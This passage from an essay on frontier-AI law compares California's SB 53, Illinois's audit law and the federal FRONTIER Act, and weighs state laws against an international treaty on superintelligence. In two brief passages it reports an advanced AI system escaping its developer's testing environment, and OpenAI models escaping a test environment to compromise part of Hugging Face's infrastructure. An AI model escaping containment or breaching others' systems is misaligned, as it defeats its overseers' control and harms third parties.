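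The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from setting stricter rules, but its own rules are stricter than SB 53's. It would require a yearly audit similar in content to Illinois's. The biggest developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, at least every six months, which Illinois doesn't require its auditors to do. These developers are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

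| Federal law | Illinois's audit | Outside checks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Floor modelled on SB 53 | Stays in force | Illinois's yearly audit |
| Ceiling modelled on SB 53 | Displaced | None |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Probably displaced | Yearly federal audit, plus a review of safeguards at the biggest companies |
| FRONTIER Act with Trahan's floor | Stays if it is "more protective" | Federal checks, perhaps with Illinois's as well |

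The third row is marked "probably" because the bill's wording leaves its effect on existing laws open to dispute. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. A state could argue that a law already in force is not "new", but the official summary lists SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets.

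Trahan's floor would raise a different problem because somebody would have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast points out. If a federal audit already covered everything in Illinois's, a company could argue that the state audit adds paperwork but no protection.

### Whether a federal law is worth losing the state laws

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argues for a federal AI law but against the one Congress first considered. He thinks AI could pose very serious national security risks within ten years, possibly within two, and that the government may then need to regulate it much more strictly. Only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional role for that work, and it can't build the necessary expertise in a few months once a crisis has begun. He therefore wants it to start building that expertise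 now, a point he credits to the writer Anton Leicht.

Under Illinois's law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to give their customers the least trouble. Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules to prevent this. A federal agency with that power could license auditors, set minimum standards and take licences away. The Great American AI Act would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which might have forced xAI to publish a better one.

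The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It would also have let state attorneys general enforce its rules, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

Bullock called this draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but still judged it "net-negative" because of its preemption clause. The clause covered any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, and the draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and testing before release.

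Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by what it does, regardless of what the legislature calls it. He cites another pork case, *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court blocked a California sales ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already did. California won in *Ross*, where no federal law preempted its rule. If Congress passes a broad preemption clause, having a large market won't protect a state's AI laws from it.

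On this reading, the draft would also have displaced part of a Texas law that bans developing AI systems with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. It might have displaced some states' child safety rules for chatbots too. Bullock was more concerned about losing the laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He sees SB 53 and its copies as a foundation for stronger laws, which he expects to become easier to pass as the risks become harder to deny.

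He would have accepted a narrower trade, in which states gave up their rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports in return for strong federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same month as his article, comes close to this trade. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, had concerns about the earlier draft but called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases.

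The FRONTIER Act is worse for the states than the earlier draft in one respect, because its preemption has no end date, while the draft's would have expired after three years. If Congress passed the bill and then stalled again, the federal rules on these subjects could become outdated, and states would have no power to improve on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects to the preemption and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

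The bill seems to leave states some room to legislate. Its preemption clause covers disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting, but it does not mention a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. A state might therefore lose the modest laws it has passed but remain free to pass the kind of ban that Newsom vetoed in SB 1047. A court could still find that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme. California and New York have also both had trouble getting a governor to sign one.

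It is also uncertain whether the federal government would provide the promised expertise. The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. He thinks the legal powers could still be worth having ready for a government that wants to use them. That benefit is smaller than the benefit of working enforcement, and too small to justify giving up state laws that are already in force.

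### Whether Mythos moved Congress more than the states did

State advocates can point to the federal bills as proof that their laws shape national policy. Another explanation is that Washington's attitude changed within weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos in April 2026.

Bullock writes that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to preempt state safety laws. After Mythos, it went beyond its voluntary testing scheme and, on June 12, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

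Obernolte looked for a Democratic partner for months before finding Trahan, who wrote that Mythos had motivated her. When the FRONTIER Act followed in July, its Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin cited an advanced AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week (quoted in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan).

Mythos probably explains the timing better than state precedent does, since SB 53 had been law for more than six months without producing a bipartisan federal bill of this kind. But the wording draws on state laws, which gave members of Congress a tested text to start from when they wanted to act quickly. Bullock found that the Great American AI Act copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost verbatim. The FRONTIER Act keeps California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and it has the 72-hour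 reporting deadline that New York and Illinois use.

It is harder to say how different the bills would have been without the states. SB 53 drew heavily on what companies were already doing, and Congress could have done the same. It would probably still have required companies to publish safety frameworks, though perhaps with different thresholds.

State laws also gave Republicans a reason to negotiate. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, and he accepted federal safety rules as part of a deal that would limit state ones. Frontier laws were only part of his motive, since states had proposed more than 1,000 AI laws in 2025 alone, by Perault and Ramaswamy's count. Still, without state laws, Trahan would have had much less to offer him.

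Her November proposal puts that bargain in doubt. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes it easier for her to insist on a floor. But a floor would let states keep adding requirements, and Obernolte sought a deal to stop that.

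## Whether state laws help or delay an international agreement

Congress took some of the wording of its AI bills from state laws, but there is little sign that other countries have done the same. Some supporters of an international treaty also think laws like California's SB 53 are far too weak because they let companies keep building more powerful models.

People who call for international rules on AI want different things. OpenAI wants common standards for releasing advanced models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to halt progress towards *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans, until someone knows how to make it safe. State laws could be a starting point for the agreement OpenAI wants, but they are much less useful for the one MIRI wants.

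### How a state law could matter abroad

Companies might apply one state's rules worldwide. On 80,000 Hours, the host Luisa Rodriguez suggested that AI companies unwilling to lose New York's business would have to change their processes "kind of globally", and Calvin agreed. This would be a version of the *Brussels effect*, in which companies follow EU rules everywhere to avoid making separate products.

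Other governments might also copy the laws. OpenAI's Lehane hopes that a national standard built from state laws will support a "US-led global framework". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed an international forum that would set standards, assess risks and share AI technology with countries and companies that follow the rules. In Lehane's plan, state laws influence other countries through a national standard passed by Congress, so the plan stalls if Congress doesn't pass one.

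Domestic rules might also help a country negotiate. *State-Level AI Governance*, an essay asherbenter wrote for a course, gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. By 1980 the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had already restricted these chemicals in aerosols, which asherbenter thinks strengthened their position in the talks. The blogger nomadsvagabonds argues in *The $100 Million Tell* that state laws also force companies to reveal information that any later system of governance will need.

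SB 1047's sponsors, who called its veto a global setback, did not say which of these effects they had hoped for.

### Which way the influence has run

SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024, three months before companies signed the Seoul commitments. This timing does not fully fit Calvin's account of the bill as the White House and Seoul promises turned into law, which suggests that California was following international commitments. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls SB 1047 the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models.

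CSIS compared nine sets of rules: the six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (a voluntary code that spells out developers' duties under the EU's AI Act), the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them.

CSIS thinks the rules evolved together because many of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047, began chairing a working group on the EU code shortly after the bill's veto. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead another of the code's groups and co-wrote the California report that Wiener based SB 53 on.

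CSIS names no foreign law or international agreement that copied or cited a US state law. SB 53 only took effect in January 2026, so foreign governments have had little time to copy it. The clearest example of American influence CSIS found was President Biden's 2023 executive order, whose computing threshold became a benchmark for EU negotiators. That order was a federal measure, which supports the argument for starting with federal policy.

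A company that wanted one set of rules worldwide would mostly have to follow the EU's, because they cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and damage to the environment. The EU code also requires outside evaluation of a model, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. California is stricter in places. For example, its deadline for reporting the most urgent incidents is 24 hours, while the EU code's shortest is two days.

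In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The piece also mentions assessments that US state laws may be poorly equipped for such events.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois also don't require companies to keep one of the promises they made in Seoul, which was to withhold models whose risks they considered unacceptable.

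### The argument for putting a treaty first

Holders of the *treaty-first position* think AI safety advocates should prioritize an international agreement over domestic laws. MIRI's argument starts from the premise that superintelligence could cause human extinction, whoever builds it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint US–Chinese pause might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries. A pause by a single state would probably gain even less than six months, since companies could train their models in another state.

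PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, likewise argues that countries won't hold back their own companies for long while others carry on.

Calvin accepts part of this. Asked about competition with China, he said some levels of regulation would require assurance that other countries would follow. He didn't think SB 1047 came close to that level, because companies said they were already doing what it required. But a law that requires little beyond what companies already do would also do little to slow a race between countries.

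Disclosure rules do even less, because a company can publish its safety framework and still train a more powerful model. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as providing only "disclosure of intentions". MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the size at which SB 53 begins to apply.

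| Operations used in training | SB 53 | EU AI Act | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No duties | No duties based on size | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | No duties | Documentation and copyright policy from 10²³ | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | No duties | Documentation and copyright policy | Banned |
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | No duties | Also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Banned |
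| Above 10²⁶ | Incident reports and disclosure; main duties only for large developers | Same as the row above | Banned |

The EU can also apply its strictest duties to smaller models that it considers especially risky.

MIRI wants the limit to apply to training because, once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control how people use it. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that testing before release and export controls both fall far short, and calls an international ban "the only solution". Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence.

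States also lack the powers such a ban would need. The Constitution leaves foreign relations to the federal government, and in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law aimed at trade with Myanmar. asherbenter concludes that states could not control imports of AI chips.

Chips are central to MIRI's plan, which would require countries to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. California can set conditions for a Chinese company that sells models in the state, but it can't send inspectors to a data centre in China.

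Treaty supporters could add that weak laws persuade people that the problem has been dealt with. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes close to this argument when it advises governments against taking smaller steps first because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". But it is warning about steps taken by countries, and it doesn't claim that state laws make people complacent. Illinois legislators passed a stronger law after California had acted, which is some evidence that they don't.

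### What state laws could contribute to a treaty

A treaty would need domestic laws to carry it out. The agreement proposed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would oblige countries to take measures at home so that others could verify restrictions on research. The strongest support for starting with domestic law also comes from MIRI. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by a MIRI staff member, praises a federal bill that would make developers give the Department of Energy detailed information about a model, including its weights, before releasing it. The post argues that such institutions would make the United States more credible in international negotiations.

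This argument would be weaker if state advocates extended it to their own laws. SB 53 does give companies and officials practice in measuring training runs, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, all of which MIRI's treaty would also use. But the reports go to state officials, who don't negotiate treaties. Illinois's auditors will check one company's compliance, whereas treaty inspectors would have to find out what chips in another country were being used for.

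The Montreal Protocol is an imperfect precedent for the same reason. The countries that regulated ozone-damaging chemicals early had limited the same chemicals that the treaty later phased out. No state limits the training of AI models, and even SB 1047 would only have banned some releases. When asherbenter wrote the essay in 2024, states were also taking different approaches to AI. That is less of a problem now that New York and Illinois have adopted most of SB 53.

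### Whether state laws would delay a treaty

State laws can't delay a treaty much if no treaty is likely. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and Miotti saw "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation" in June 2026. nomadsvagabonds thinks anyone who expects transformative AI this decade would be close to negligent to wait for an "improbable global pause".

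Interest in an agreement has grown since then. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* mentions a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that heads of state issued the same month. Thousands of AI company employees have asked the US government to support an international effort to prepare ways of pacing AI development, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

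These developments fall short of a treaty, but they mean that campaigners give up more by spending time on other campaigns than they did in 2025. State laws could also delay an agreement through OpenAI's plan, although neither MIRI nor ControlAI argues this. If governments agreed on common standards for releasing models, they might feel less pressure to agree on a halt.

Supporters of state laws could reply that campaigns for state laws and for an international agreement use different people and money, though Calvin, Lehane and nomadsvagabonds do not say so. ControlAI (2026) had fewer than 15 staff, did much of its early work with British lawmakers and had one employee each in Canada and Germany. Few of its staff would otherwise have been lobbying in Sacramento.

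The separation is less clear among funders. nomadsvagabonds complains that AI safety organisations have neglected state campaigns and urges longtermist donors, who also fund work on international governance, to correct this. CSIS found that some of the same civil society groups worked on both the EU code and US state bills, sometimes with money from the same philanthropies. A donor may therefore have to choose between a state campaign and a treaty campaign, even if the two campaigns do not compete for staff.

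### If dangerous models become cheap to train

Calvin conceded to 80,000 Hours that if somebody could make a dangerous model for $10,000, it would get out regardless of California's liability law. He didn't think "any state law is really going to do the trick" if training methods improved dramatically. He saw SB 1047 as a bet that dangerous models would be large and expensive.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If the first dangerous model costs $100 million to train, then at that rate, and with chip prices unchanged, training an equally capable model would cost $10,000 eight to nine years later. Cheaper chips or a sudden breakthrough would shorten that time.

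A dangerous model could fall below the state laws' threshold much earlier. If the first such model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a developer could match it with 10²⁶ a year later. SB 53 applies only above 10²⁶, so it would not cover the new model unless legislators had lowered the threshold.

Training that needs little computing power would also undermine a treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring data centres would no longer be enough if people could train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, which they doubt anyone could monitor. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check their work. Unlike a state law, a treaty could attempt this across many countries.

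### Supporting both routes

Many treaty supporters also want domestic laws, sometimes before the treaty. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls on countries to act at home first and then build pressure for an international agreement. *A Narrow Path*, also by ControlAI, proposes the same order. The group has also drafted a British bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), though bills of this type rarely become law.

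MIRI prefers a full agreement but also describes a gradual route that begins with the United States and China sharing information and making joint declarations. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes easier laws as possible "stepping stones" to more ambitious ones, though less directly useful.

These groups disagree with the state campaigns more about what a law should do than about whether domestic laws should come first. ControlAI wants national bans and licensing, which go far beyond SB 53. PauseAI is unusual in giving a state a role. While it campaigns for a global treaty, it wants the United States, "or California, specifically", to pause the training of the most powerful models.

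Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported SB 1047. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* also lists them as endorsers of a campaign for Canada to negotiate an international regime prohibiting superintelligence.
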